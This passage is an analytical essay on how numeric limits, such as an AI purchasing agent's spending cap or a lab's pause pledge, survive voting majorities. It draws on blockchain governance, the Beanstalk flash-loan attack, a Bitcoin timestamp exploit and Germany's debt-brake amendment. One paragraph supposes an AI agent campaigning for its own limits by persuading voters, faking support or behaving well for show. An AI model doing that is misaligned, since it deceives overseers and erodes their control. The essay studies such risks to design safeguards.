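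The February 2026 rewrite made a larger change. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic, to avoid slowing down, had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes the limit weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company has most reason to skimp on safeguards. The reasoning resembles Amodei's case against stopping alone and may be sound, but it means a competitor's progress can release Anthropic from the commitment.

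Anthropic revised the policy again in July. The new version included a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra summarises as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In the autumn, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report as showing that it already has. McCandlish promised a report on the company's position under the policy, so Anthropic will again be the first to judge whether it has crossed its own threshold.

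The rule for amending the 14-day wait appears equally simple, since Anthropic adopted the wait on its own and can change it the same way. It would be useful to add the firms' asymmetric rule. Under it, Anthropic could lengthen the wait or widen its coverage at once, but would have to announce any loosening 90 days in advance and let the embedded evaluators publish their opinion first. Anthropic could still repeal this promise, but if it kept to the notice period, critics, employees and lawmakers would have time to respond.

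A law would take the decision away from the company, but Anthropic's lobbying gives some reason to doubt that it would support a strong one. A draft bill it promoted in October would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told readers on X to judge the company by such actions, and predicted that it would keep opposing strong legislation.

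In his November essay, Amodei instead writes that federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states go further, and that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under such a law, a state could require a wait of 120 days even if Congress had chosen 60. To allow faster development, a later Congress could shorten the federal wait by an ordinary vote, but it would also have to override the state's law.

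## Holding the limit against a voting majority

When the acceptance check is at the bank, no single firm can rewrite it, but a coalition with enough votes still can. The six firms from the earlier example want to raise the ceiling to $50,000, and the other four want to keep it at $5,000.

### Three routes round a limit

The six firms can let the agent raise the cap to $5,000, the top of its range, an outcome the four cautious firms accepted when they agreed to the range. At 10 percent every 14 days, the cap takes 32 weeks to rise from $1,000 to that limit.

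A coalition can also amend the limits if it has the votes. If it raised the ceiling to $50,000 but kept the old rate limit, the agent would need 25 more increases to bring the cap from $5,000 to $50,000, which would take at least 48 weeks. But the coalition could usually remove the step limit in the same vote, and the cap could then rise to $50,000 at once.

A voting majority can also replace the software that runs the check. It might instruct the bank to install a different program, or move its money to another bank and write new rules there, leaving the old limit applied to an empty account.

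A limit is as strong as the easiest of these routes. If a route has several steps, the coalition needs enough votes for the hardest of them, so the number of votes that protects a limit is

votes needed = min over routes (max over the steps of each route)

Suppose the ten firms require nine votes to raise the ceiling but only six to change their voting rules. Six firms can cut the requirement from nine to six and then raise the ceiling. A majority can also get around the limit by admitting new members. If raising the ceiling takes 70 percent of the members and a simple majority can admit new ones, the six firms need to admit only four allies to hold 10 of 14 votes, or 71 percent.

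In the code of a test network for the blockchain platform gno.land, changes to the set of validators have to go through a dedicated program with its own authorisation. According to a comment in the code, a supermajority could have bypassed that program with a general proposal for changing system parameters, so the developers made general proposals fail when they target the validator set.

### What each voting threshold permits and blocks

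As with split signing keys, if a change needs k votes out of n, then n − k + 1 voters can block it. The table compares four thresholds for the ten firms. Its last column is based on the earlier assumption that each firm has an 80 percent chance of answering within a day.

| Votes needed | Firms that can oppose a higher cap and still lose | Firms that can block the repair of a bad bound | Chance that enough firms answer within a day |
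|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 97% |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 88% |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

Suppose somebody typed 50,000 instead of 5,000 when the firms set the ceiling. If changing the ceiling takes six of the ten votes, the error stays only if at least five firms want to keep it. If it takes nine, two firms that like the extra room can block the correction. A unanimity rule lets any one firm block a looser cap, but it also lets any one firm keep a mistake that the other nine want to fix.

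Intersect's *Technical Rationale for Guardrails*, written for an interim version of the Cardano blockchain's constitution, states that a voting threshold below 50 percent for critical settings would endanger the network's security, while one that is too high might make effective governance impossible.

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, could be amended only if every state agreed. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the states never amended them. The states eventually replaced the Articles with a new constitution, which took effect once nine of the thirteen had ratified it. A very high threshold for amendments may therefore push people towards replacing the whole system, because replacement has a lower threshold or none.

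The firms could make repairs easier by requiring seven votes to raise the ceiling and only four to lower it. Four firms could then correct the typing error, but they could also cut the ceiling to $100, and the other six would be one vote short of restoring it. If raising it took six votes instead, the two groups could keep reversing each other's changes. A sensible compromise is to let four firms lower the ceiling to an agreed minimum, such as $2,500, and require seven votes to go below it.

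### How Sky, Cardano and Lux divide the power

Sky, Cardano and Lux all put numeric limits on settings that people change by vote, but they protect those limits against very different parties.

| What it takes to | Sky's SP-BEAM | Cardano | Lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a value across its range | One ordinary vote | One vote for many settings, with people judging the pace | A series of votes 14 days apart, if the change excludes people |
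| Change the range | One ordinary vote | At least 65 percent of active voting stake, plus a committee's approval | No vote can do it |
| Replace the software | One ordinary vote | A vote with a threshold of 51 to 80 percent, a committee's approval, and operators who upgrade | Operators who install a new release |

In Sky, the limits bind only the operator who changes the rates. ChainSecurity's audit treats Sky's governance (the token holders and the programs that carry out their votes) as fully trusted. Governance can reset the minimum, maximum and step to let a rate take any value, and it can dismiss the operator.

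That is acceptable in SP-BEAM because the token holders wanted to delegate a task while keeping control of it. The same design would suit the ten firms if they trusted each other and worried only about the agent, but it would not protect the four cautious firms from the majority.

In Cardano, holders of the currency, ada, delegate their votes to representatives. The operators of the stake pools that produce the network's blocks also vote on some matters. An appendix to Cardano's constitution contains *guardrails*, or limits on individual settings. When someone submits a proposal to change a setting, a script checks it before any vote. For example, the script rejects a fixed transaction fee below 0.1 ada or above 10 ada. It also rejects changes to any setting the guardrails don't list.

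The script enforces ranges but none of the rate limits. For example, one guardrail keeps the treasury cut, the share of newly released ada that goes to a common fund, between 10 and 30 percent, and the script enforces this range. The guardrail also forbids changing the share more than once in 36 epochs, or about six months, but the script can't enforce this limit because it has no access to the history of changes. An earlier version, Cardano's *Appendix I*, had the same rule and explanation, so the gap has remained through at least one revision.

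Most limits on step size are recommendations, such as changing the block size by at most 10 kilobytes per epoch. The transaction fee has no step limit, so one successful vote could raise it a hundredfold, from the bottom of its range to the top. The firms' check avoids this weakness by keeping the current cap and the date of the last increase in its own record.

People have to enforce the rest. A Constitutional Committee must approve almost every proposal as constitutional before it takes effect, so the committee should reject a second change to the treasury cut within six months. However, voters can remove committee members or declare no confidence in the whole committee without the committee's approval. The threshold may be anywhere from 51 to 90 percent for changing the committee and from 51 to 75 percent for a no-confidence vote.

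Voters can amend the constitution, including the guardrails and the script, if they meet a threshold that can be set from 65 to 90 percent of the active voting stake. The active stake excludes ada that nobody has delegated, ada delegated to inactive representatives, and ada whose holders have chosen to abstain. If half of all ada counted as active, holders of about a third of all ada could amend every guardrail at the 65 percent threshold.

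Replacing the software may take fewer votes than amending the constitution, which requires 65 percent. The script doesn't check proposals for a *hard fork*, an upgrade that is incompatible with the old software, and the threshold for approving one may be set between 51 and 80 percent. If this threshold and the one for changing the committee were both 51 percent, a coalition with 51 percent among both the representatives and the pool operators could appoint a friendly committee and then replace the software. The actual thresholds may be higher. Operators also have to install the upgrade, and a guardrail recommends waiting until pools with 85 percent of the active stake are ready for it, but people have to enforce that recommendation too.

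Cardano's drafters left hard forks outside the script because a faulty script might otherwise block every upgrade, including the one that would repair it. They also decided that when the script and the written guardrail conflict, the script prevails until a vote corrects it. A programming error can therefore set the effective limit for a while, even if voters thought they had approved a different one.

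A smaller rule requires each proposal to meet the guardrails in force on the day someone submits it, whatever amendments pass later. A coalition therefore has to pass an amendment publicly before it can submit a setting that the amendment would permit, which gives dissenters some warning.

Lux validators vote, in proportion to their stakes, on values within the range, but they can't vote on the range itself or on the rules for issuing new tokens. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, a majority of the stake must not be able to widen the range, so it changes only when operators choose to run a new release.

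This protection is limited, because the validators who hold most of the stake can install a release with a wider range. But unlike a vote, which binds even the validators who opposed it, a release binds only those who install it. If the others refuse, the network may split in two, and both halves could lose users and value.

A release can also bypass the step limit. If a new range excludes the current value, the program immediately moves the value to the nearest bound. For example, if a release raised the lower bound on the minimum stake to 50,000 LUX, the minimum would rise from 2,000 LUX to 50,000 LUX in one step. The same change by vote would take well over a year.

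Lux's *node* (2026), a version of the network's main software published on 9 September, lists a package with the same name and description as the one that disappeared from the other software. The developers probably moved the design into the main program. The listing doesn't show whether validators have ever used the package to change a setting, so the case for the design is still based on reasoning.

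### Whether slow steps give a minority time to act

According to the Lux documentation, a majority raising the minimum stake to squeeze out other validators would need 1.6 years to reach the upper bound of 100,000 LUX. The documentation claims that those validators could use this time to organise, exit, or fork the system by leaving with a copy and running it under different rules.

The 1.6 years is the time until the last increase, and the smallest validators fall below the minimum much sooner. A validator with exactly 2,000 LUX falls below it at the first increase, and one with 3,000 LUX at the fifth, eight weeks later. Both may finish their current lock-up period, which could have anywhere from a day to a year left, but they can't begin another. Only validators with close to 100,000 LUX get the full 1.6 years.

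Organising also gets harder as the minimum rises, because each validator that drops out loses its vote. Its owner can still delegate the tokens to a larger validator, but delegators can't vote. The developers recognised this problem in a separate rule, which stops validators from raising the minimum fee for delegators above 20 percent, on the grounds that delegators are the one group that can't defend itself by voting.

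Dissenting validators have no veto, so they have to win over part of the majority or buy more stake. The slow schedule helps them somewhat with persuasion, because the coalition has to win 42 votes, and members who wanted a modest increase may leave once they see how far the others want to go. A single defeat would only delay the remaining members, though, since they can propose the same step again.

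Exit is the easiest of the three options to defend. No lock-up lasts longer than a year, so every validator can withdraw its stake before the minimum reaches 100,000 LUX. The tokens may be worth less by then, particularly if many validators sell at once.

Forking Lux is feasible but difficult. Most of its software is public, under a licence that lets anyone copy it. The developers keep three parts private: a program that matches trades, another for computing on encrypted data, and code for graphics processors. Anyone creating a fork would have to rebuild these or do without them, and would also need users who accept the fork's tokens. Copying the ledger duplicates every balance, but a token that stands for a dollar in a bank account can't be redeemed twice, so its issuer has to choose which ledger's tokens to redeem.

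The claim therefore holds fairly well for large validators facing a majority that acts only by vote. It fails for the smallest ones, and it doesn't apply to a majority that installs a new release.

### When a minority can leave with an AI system

A minority can split from a blockchain and continue its own version unusually easily, because every participant can keep a full copy of the ledger. This may be harder with an AI system if one side controls the weights, data or hardware it depends on.

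The four cautious firms could leave and take a copy of the purchasing agent if they had its instructions, memory and tools, and if the model were available to anyone. They would run the copy on their own server and open an account with a $5,000 ceiling. They would lose the discounts ten firms get by ordering together, and perhaps the right to use the other firms' purchase records. A majority with the only copy has little reason to hand it over during a dispute, so the firms should agree from the start that each member receives a complete copy every month.

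If one side refuses to share the weights, those who leave can take the model's instructions but can't run the model. An employee who resigns from an AI company over a safety rule is in this position, and so is a minority shareholder who sells. Even a minority that has the weights may not have enough chips to run a very large model, and privacy law or a contract may forbid it from copying the training data. In such cases, a long warning gives people time to object but doesn't enable them to leave with a working system.

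Leaving can also make the original system less safe. When the four cautious firms go, the remaining six agree with each other, and even a rule of unanimity no longer restrains them. This does little harm to the four if the agent spends only the six firms' money, but if it could write harmful software or manipulate people, the damage would reach former members and people who had never been members. For those risks, the right to leave is a poor substitute for a limit that the majority can't change.

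### Delays before a vote takes effect

A delay between a vote and its execution gives people time to react to the result. When SP-BEAM started, Sky's ordinary votes had an 18-hour delay. A technical team might find malicious code in a proposal within that time, but four firms could not open a bank account and notify their suppliers. If leaving takes the firms 45 days, a 60-day delay would be enough, provided each firm can withdraw its share of the money before the new ceiling applies.

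The delay must also apply to votes to shorten it. Otherwise the six firms could reduce it to zero and raise the ceiling the same day. The text of the proposal must stay fixed while people examine it. Cardano requires each proposal to include the hash of a document that nobody may alter after submission, so anyone can check whether the text has changed.

For critical settings, Cardano's guardrails also provide that at least 90 days should normally pass between publishing a proposal and submitting it for a vote. Unlike a delay after the vote, this notice period gives opponents a chance to change the result, but they have to act without knowing whether the proposal will pass. The script can't enforce the notice period, and the guardrail allows a shorter one during a serious incident, which includes any "major incident" with a "significant impact" on the network. A majority that wants to move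 quickly might find that description easy to meet.

Delays also hold up corrections. With a 60-day delay, a $50,000 ceiling that the firms had set by mistake would stay in force for two months after they voted to correct it. A freeze on payments could limit the damage, much as Sky's emergency vote can pause SP-BEAM without the usual delay. Such a vote must only be able to pause, because if it could also loosen limits, it would become the easiest way for a majority to avoid the delay.

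### Clauses that no vote can change

Besides a high threshold and a delay, the four cautious firms could propose a clause that fixes the ceiling at $5,000 forever and forbids anyone to change the clause itself. Cardano's constitution has no such clause. It caps the total supply of ada at 45 billion, but its amendment article makes no exception for that cap.

Legal philosophers have long debated whether such a clause can bind a later majority. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, asks whether an amendment rule can lawfully change itself. Suppose the firms' rule is that six votes can change any rule, and six firms use it to require ten votes for every later change. The new rule is valid only because the old rule authorised it, yet the two contradict each other.

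The Danish jurist Alf Ross concluded that an amendment rule can't validly be used to change itself. He treated legal change as a deduction, with the old rule as a premise and the new rule as the conclusion, and a valid deduction from consistent premises can't contradict one of them. To explain how amendment rules change in practice, he supposed that an unwritten higher rule authorises the change. That higher rule could never change, because no rule stands above it.

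Many, including the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, reply that the old rule ends when the new one begins, so the two never apply together. Suber answers that this keeps people from having to obey contradictory rules but doesn't make the deduction valid. He accepts the contradiction but denies that it matters. He found that 47 of the 50 American states had used an amendment rule to change that same rule, with little controversy among lawyers. In his view, a rule is law because the people and officials of a system accept it, whether or not it follows logically from an earlier rule.

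The same argument undermines the unamendable clause. If acceptance makes a rule valid, a clause that forbids its own repeal lasts only as long as people accept it. It may last forever, but a later generation can always decide that the earlier one had no right to bind it. Suber concludes that law "can tolerate paradox but cannot tolerate immutability". He also describes a see-saw method, in which one amendment procedure changes another and the second then changes the first, so a clause that can't amend itself may still be amended by a different procedure.

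A court can recognise a change that the old rules did not allow, but a program can't, and this difference helps the four firms. If the bank's program has no command for raising the ceiling, even ten signatures will not raise it. People still choose which program to use, however, and the six firms can take their business to another bank. An unamendable clause in software therefore prevents amendment but not replacement. It binds people completely only when they can't replace the program, for example because it holds money that nothing else can release.

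The main objection to such clauses is that nobody can correct an error in them. If a typing mistake set the ceiling at $50,000 instead of $5,000, all ten firms could agree that it was wrong and still be unable to change it. Their only remedy would be to abandon the account and start again. Even a correct ceiling would become outdated. If prices doubled, $5,000 would cover half as much as the firms had intended.

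Lux's releases and Cardano's hard forks both allow repairs, but a majority can also use them for other changes. No program can reliably tell repairs from other changes in new code, but for a single number such as the ceiling, the firms could allow votes to lower it and never to raise it. Votes could then correct a ceiling set too high by mistake. A ceiling set too low, say $500, would be permanent, but people could still sign the larger orders by hand. This works only for a parameter with a clearly safer direction. A coalition could still make the agent useless by lowering the ceiling too far, so a cut should need at least seven votes.

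An expiry date suits more kinds of parameter. The firms could rule out any change to the ceiling for two years, after which nine votes could change it or fix it for another two. The six firms would have to wait up to two years and then win over three more. An error in the ceiling would also last up to two years, so before choosing the period the firms should ask how long they could tolerate a ceiling ten times too high.

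## Cases in which a majority pressed on a fixed limit

There appears to be no published case of a self-modifying AI system whose numeric limits had to hold against a hostile majority. The closest is the experiment by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz with six voting AI modules, but it did not include a hostile majority. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, gives its settings defaults and ranges. One setting caps the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that models may process in a mission. Its default is 100,000 and its maximum is 10 million, so whoever controls the setting could raise it a hundredfold without changing the range. Anthropic dropped a real limit when it withdrew its pledge to pause, but it acted as a single owner, not as a voting majority.

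The evidence therefore has to come from other rule-based systems: two blockchain networks, a digital currency project, the German constitution and the European Union's budget rules. Their voting mechanics carry over well, because a two-thirds threshold or a delay works the same way whether people are voting on a public budget or an agent's spending cap.

Unlike a public budget, an AI agent might campaign to have its own limit raised. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem of their licensing scheme. A capable agent could persuade voters, fake grassroots support or behave well for show in order to win a vote granting it more computing power. Agents might also have votes themselves. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) sets out a cap on AI agents' share of the votes in organisations governed by token holders, but reports that no such organisation enforces one.

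### Steem: bought votes and a fork

Steem is a blockchain that supports the social media site Steemit. People who lock up STEEM tokens can vote for witnesses, the operators who produce its blocks. According to *SteemOps* (2021), each user can vote for up to 30 witnesses, and the top 20 produce nearly all the blocks. Because users can vote for more witnesses than there are top places, a coalition with 51 percent of the votes can fill all 20.

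In early 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of another blockchain network, TRON, acquired a large stake in Steem. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on projects governed by token holders, puts it at 30 percent of all STEEM, while a news report carried by Cryptonewz (2020) gives perhaps 20 percent. On 24 February the witnesses installed software that disabled voting with the tokens he had acquired.

That limit lasted seven days. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported that the cryptocurrency exchanges Huobi, Binance and Poloniex locked up more than 42 million STEEM on 2 March. Sun's side used the resulting votes to replace all 20 leading witnesses and install a new release that restored its own stake. The witnesses had created the limit by installing software, so anyone with enough votes to replace the witnesses could remove it the same way.

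Both sides claimed to be defending the rules. The witnesses had disabled votes that Sun had paid for, and he said he was protecting private property from "malicious hackers", according to ForkLog. Binance soon withdrew its votes, and Sun promised that everyone else would withdraw theirs too. But The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reported that TRON and Steemit had already announced they would stay in control for four to six weeks.

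Steem had a long waiting period for unlocking tokens but none for voting with newly locked ones. Holders who unlock their tokens receive them in thirteen weekly portions, so the exchanges could have recovered only about 3.2 million of their 42 million STEEM each week. The tokens they locked up on 2 March influenced the vote that same day. If Steem had made holders wait thirteen weeks before voting with new stake, the witnesses would have had until June to respond.

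The opponents instead left Steem, which Sun still controlled, and launched Hive on 20 March, 18 days after the takeover. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) lists Hive as a hard fork of Steem. Hive gave holders one HIVE for each STEEM but excluded Sun's stake.

Hive's founders could leave because they had a full copy of the ledger, but they also needed outside help. Binance and Huobi, which had backed the takeover, agreed to distribute HIVE to their customers. The founders could also decide whose balances to copy, which let them exclude Sun. A majority that starts a fork could exclude a minority in the same way.

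### Beanstalk: a majority that lasted one transaction

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to keep a stable value. Its emergency procedure could carry out a proposal with at least 66 percent of the votes after 24 hours. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), voters did not need to have held their tokens for any minimum time.

On 17 April 2022 an attacker met both conditions:

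1. The attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine but contained hidden instructions, as *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes.
2. The attacker waited 24 hours.
3. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a *flash loan*, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction or the whole transaction is cancelled.
4. With this money, the attacker acquired a large majority of the votes, approved the proposal and transferred about $182 million of Beanstalk's funds.
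5. The attacker repaid the loan.

Everything from the loan to the repayment happened in a single transaction. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* puts the attacker's share of the votes at 80 percent, and *Blockchain Large Language Models* (2023) puts it at 67 percent. Either share was enough to pass the proposal, and the platform collapsed.

The 24-hour delay gave almost no useful warning because it ended before the hostile majority existed. Until then, people could see only a proposal with a charitable description and a sponsor who had few votes. *Blockchain Large Language Models* estimates that its attack-detection program would have given Beanstalk 30 seconds to respond before the transaction went through. That might be enough time for an automatic freeze, but not for a person to understand the problem and act.

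A one-day delay after the vote would have been much more useful. The attacker had to repay the loan at once, so they could not have kept the votes for another day. The proposal would have failed if the program had counted the votes again before carrying it out. Even with a single count, people would have had a day to stop it.

The lending system Maker, which later became Sky, added such a delay before anyone attacked it. Researchers warned Maker on 7 February 2020 that somebody could take it over by vote (*The Decentralized Financial Crisis*, 2020). Eleven days later they explained that flash loans increased the risk. On 21 February Maker announced a 24-hour delay, the same length as Beanstalk's.

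A longer process does not help if opponents stop paying attention. In 2024 a group that wanted to pass an unpopular proposal at Compound, another lending system, bought tokens through 29 accounts over four months. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that the group held more than 680,000 tokens, while members suspected it held about 325,000. The group's first two proposals failed, but each proposal drew fewer opposing votes than the last. On the third attempt, votes arrived in the last 34 minutes of voting, too late for most opponents to react. Compound later gave a designated party the power to veto proposals.

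Six of the ten purchasing firms could use the same tactic by proposing a higher ceiling every month until the others stopped turning up. A minimum interval between similar proposals would help. Counting absences as votes against would also help, although it would make repairs harder.

### Bitcoin: a step limit that depends on false dates

Bitcoin provides a numeric limit that is very similar to the purchasing agent's. Its miners add blocks to the ledger by solving computational puzzles and earn a reward for each block. The network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzles every 2,016 blocks, which should take about 14 days:

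new difficulty = old difficulty × (14 days / measured time)

Each adjustment can raise or lower the difficulty by at most a factor of 4, as *51% Attack via Difficulty Increase with a Small Quantum Miner* (2024) explains. Adjustments must be at least 2,016 blocks apart. Every participant's software applies both limits, so there is no single check for an owner to remove.

But miners write the dates on their own blocks. *Theoretical Bitcoin Attacks with less than Half of the Computational Power* (2013) discusses a known weakness in how the software uses these dates. The software measures the time from the first block in each group of 2,016 to the last, and ignores the gap between one group and the next. Miners with more than half of the computing power can put very early dates on nearly all their blocks and the real date only on the last block of each group. The next group then appears to start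 in the past, and the software counts the same days again.

If a coalition mines blocks at the network's normal speed and dates each group as if it had started near day 0, the formula gives these results.

| Group of 2,016 blocks | Real time taken | Measured time | Difficulty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 days | 14 days | 100% |
| 2 | 14 days | 28 days | 50% |
| 3 | 7 days | 35 days | 20% |
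| 4 | 2.8 days | 37.8 days | 7.4% |
| 5 | 1.0 day | 38.8 days | 2.7% |
| 6 | 0.4 days | 39.2 days | 1.0% |

After about 39 days, the difficulty has fallen to 1 percent of its original level, and the miners can earn rewards about 100 times as fast. The largest reduction is by a factor of 2.8, so the step limit of 4 never applies. The minimum interval also shrinks, from two weeks to about nine hours by the sixth group, because it depends on the number of blocks and not on real time.

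A tighter step limit would only spread the change over more adjustments. *51% Attack via Difficulty Increase with a Small Quantum Miner* describes a different, theoretical attack. If each adjustment can change the difficulty by at most a factor of 2, the attacker needs 8 adjustments to raise it to 256 times its starting level and another 18 to lower it to about a thousandth of the starting level.

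No one is known to have used false dates to lower Bitcoin's difficulty in this way. *Coinbugs* (2021), a catalogue of faults in blockchain software, cites a successful attack of this type on a smaller network, Verge. On Bitcoin, an attacking coalition would need an enormous amount of computing power, and anybody could see the false dates. The other participants could install software that rejects the coalition's blocks, but this would split the network if the coalition continued.

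The simplest repair is to measure each group from the last block of the previous one, so that no gap goes uncounted. *Timestamp Manipulation* (2025) proposes further protections for networks that adjust difficulty after each block. These networks could limit the measured time before using it, take the median of several measurements, and limit how far the difficulty can fall at once. Difficulty would then adjust more slowly when many miners suddenly leave. The purchasing agent's check avoids the problem by using a clock that the agent cannot set, but the firms must also ensure that a voting majority cannot set it.

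### Germany: changing what counts towards the limit

Germany's constitution has limited new government borrowing to 0.35 percent of GDP since 2009, Courthouse News reports. Amending this "debt brake" takes a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

After the election of 23 February 2025, the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) wanted to borrow much more for defence and infrastructure. In the new Bundestag, the right-wing AfD and the Left would together have enough seats to block a constitutional amendment. The CDU/CSU and SPD could still reach two-thirds in the outgoing Bundestag with the support of the Greens, according to Noerr's *Federal Constitutional Court dismisses summary motions against resolution by 20th Bundestag* (2025). They therefore asked the outgoing Bundestag to vote before the new one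 met on 25 March.

The CDU/CSU and SPD agreed on the plan on 4 March, published the bill on 10 March and reached a deal with the Greens on 14 March. The Bundestag passed the bill on 18 March by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed, according to its official record. The Bundesrat approved it on 21 March, 17 days after the first agreement, with 53 of its 69 votes (OSW, 2025).

The amendment kept the federal government's limit at 0.35 percent of GDP but changed what counts towards it. It exempted spending on defence and certain related purposes above 1 percent of GDP, along with a special fund of 500 billion euros. If Germany spent 3 percent of GDP on these purposes, it could borrow 2 percent of GDP outside the limit, nearly six times what the limit allows. The purchasing firms could do something similar by keeping the $5,000 ceiling and voting that furniture orders no longer count towards it.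 A program that checks only whether the ceiling has changed would not detect this.

Opponents went to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), arguing that the outgoing Bundestag no longer had the legitimacy to change the constitution. Some also objected to the short timetable. In one case the applicants said that such a complex matter required at least three weeks, according to the court's 2025 order. The court held that the old Bundestag kept its full powers until the new one convened. In another case about the lack of time, it refused to stop the vote but did not decide whether the timetable was lawful. The liberal FDP, which had lost all its seats in the election, later sued over the special fund, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Former German govt party files lawsuit*.

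At the first reading, the CDU/CSU and SPD cited Russia's war against Ukraine and uncertainty about American policy as reasons to hurry (Bundestag, 2025). People who agreed with them could see the amendment as a necessary repair, while the AfD's leader called it an attack on the constitution, and a voting threshold cannot settle which view was right.

The threshold gave the Greens considerable influence. On 13 March the CDU/CSU leader, Friedrich Merz, offered 50 billion euros from the special fund for climate and related spending, and the version that passed included 100 billion. But the threshold could not protect the incoming minority, because the majority chose to vote while the old members were still in office. The ten firms could close this gap by requiring a second vote on any amendment passed shortly before a change in membership.

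### How often governments stay within numeric limits

The European Union's fiscal rules provide a count over many years, which single cases cannot. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares each member state's finances with four numeric rules. Until 2024, it counted a country as compliant if it met these tests:

- **Deficit:** no more than 3 percent of GDP, or up to 3.5 percent for a single year.
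- **Debt:** below 60 percent of GDP, or with the excess shrinking by a twentieth a year on average over three years.
- **Structural balance** (the budget balance adjusted for the state of the economy): at or above the country's medium-term target, or improving by at least 0.5 percent of GDP a year.
- **Spending:** growing no faster than the economy's estimated long-run rate, minus a margin for countries that still had to improve their structural balance.

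Between 1998 and 2021, EU member states complied in slightly more than half of all cases, averaged over countries, years and rules. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland complied at least two-thirds of the time, while Portugal, Greece, Italy and France did so a third of the time or less. These figures ignore legal exceptions, so a country could fail a test without breaking EU law. They also apply some rules to years before those rules existed.

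From 2011 the EU tolerated deviations of up to 0.5 percent of GDP from its structural balance and spending rules. In the following years, the average shortfall under both rules moved towards 0.5 percent, which suggests that governments treated the tolerance as part of their allowance. Similarly, if the purchasing firms' check accepted increases of up to 10.5 percent to allow for rounding, the firms should expect the agent to ask for 10.5 percent.

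The governments subject to the rules also have a say in enforcing and changing them. In November 2003 the Council, in which their ministers vote, rejected a European Commission proposal for stronger action against Germany and France. A reform in 2005 then gave more weight to the state of the economy.

The 2024 reform also changed the debt test. A country with debt of 120 percent of GDP previously had to reduce it by about 3 percentage points a year, but now has to reduce it by only 1. A government that cuts its debt by 2 points a year would have failed the old test but would pass the new one, so a compliance rate may rise only because the rules have become easier.

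A program can reject an excessive cap before it takes effect, but a government knows its final deficit only after the year has ended, and a recession can push it over the limit against its wishes. The European figures therefore don't imply that a spending cap enforced by software fails half the time. They are more relevant to limits that people have to enforce, such as Cardano's rule against changing its treasury cut twice in six months.

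### Comparing the cases

| | What happened to the limit | Did delay give a real warning? | Could the minority leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steem | Sun's side removed it after seven days | No, because new stake could vote at once | Yes, with a copy of the ledger |
| Beanstalk | The attacker got round it with borrowed votes | No, because the delay came before the votes | No, the attack took one transaction |
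| Bitcoin | Still in force, with a known way round it | Probably, because an attack would take weeks and leave visible false dates | Yes, by running different software |
| Germany | The required majority amended it | Yes, but opponents lacked the votes to use it | No practical way |

A delay was of little use unless opponents could see the threat and act on it. The German opposition knew the plan two weeks before the vote but could only go to court. Steem's opponents had no warning of the exchanges' votes, yet they protected much of what they cared about because they could leave afterwards and found Hive. A minority that depends on an AI model whose weights it cannot copy would be closer to the German opposition's position, because it could not leave and take the model with it.

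The original limit did not stop the side with enough votes in any of the three real contests. But three cases cannot show how often limits fail. Even if they were a random sample, three failures out of three would be consistent with a true failure rate as low as 37 percent (one-sided 95 percent confidence bound). They are also far from random, because people write about dramatic takeovers more often than about coalitions that looked at a limit and gave up.

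A few cases can still disprove a general claim. Beanstalk shows that a 24-hour delay and a 66 percent threshold do not always protect a system, and Hive shows that a minority can sometimes leave successfully. Estimating how often either happens would require a list of all attempts, including failures such as the first two proposals at Compound. Researchers could compile such a list for the many blockchain systems that keep public records of rejected proposals, but it would omit attempts that a coalition abandoned before submitting a proposal.
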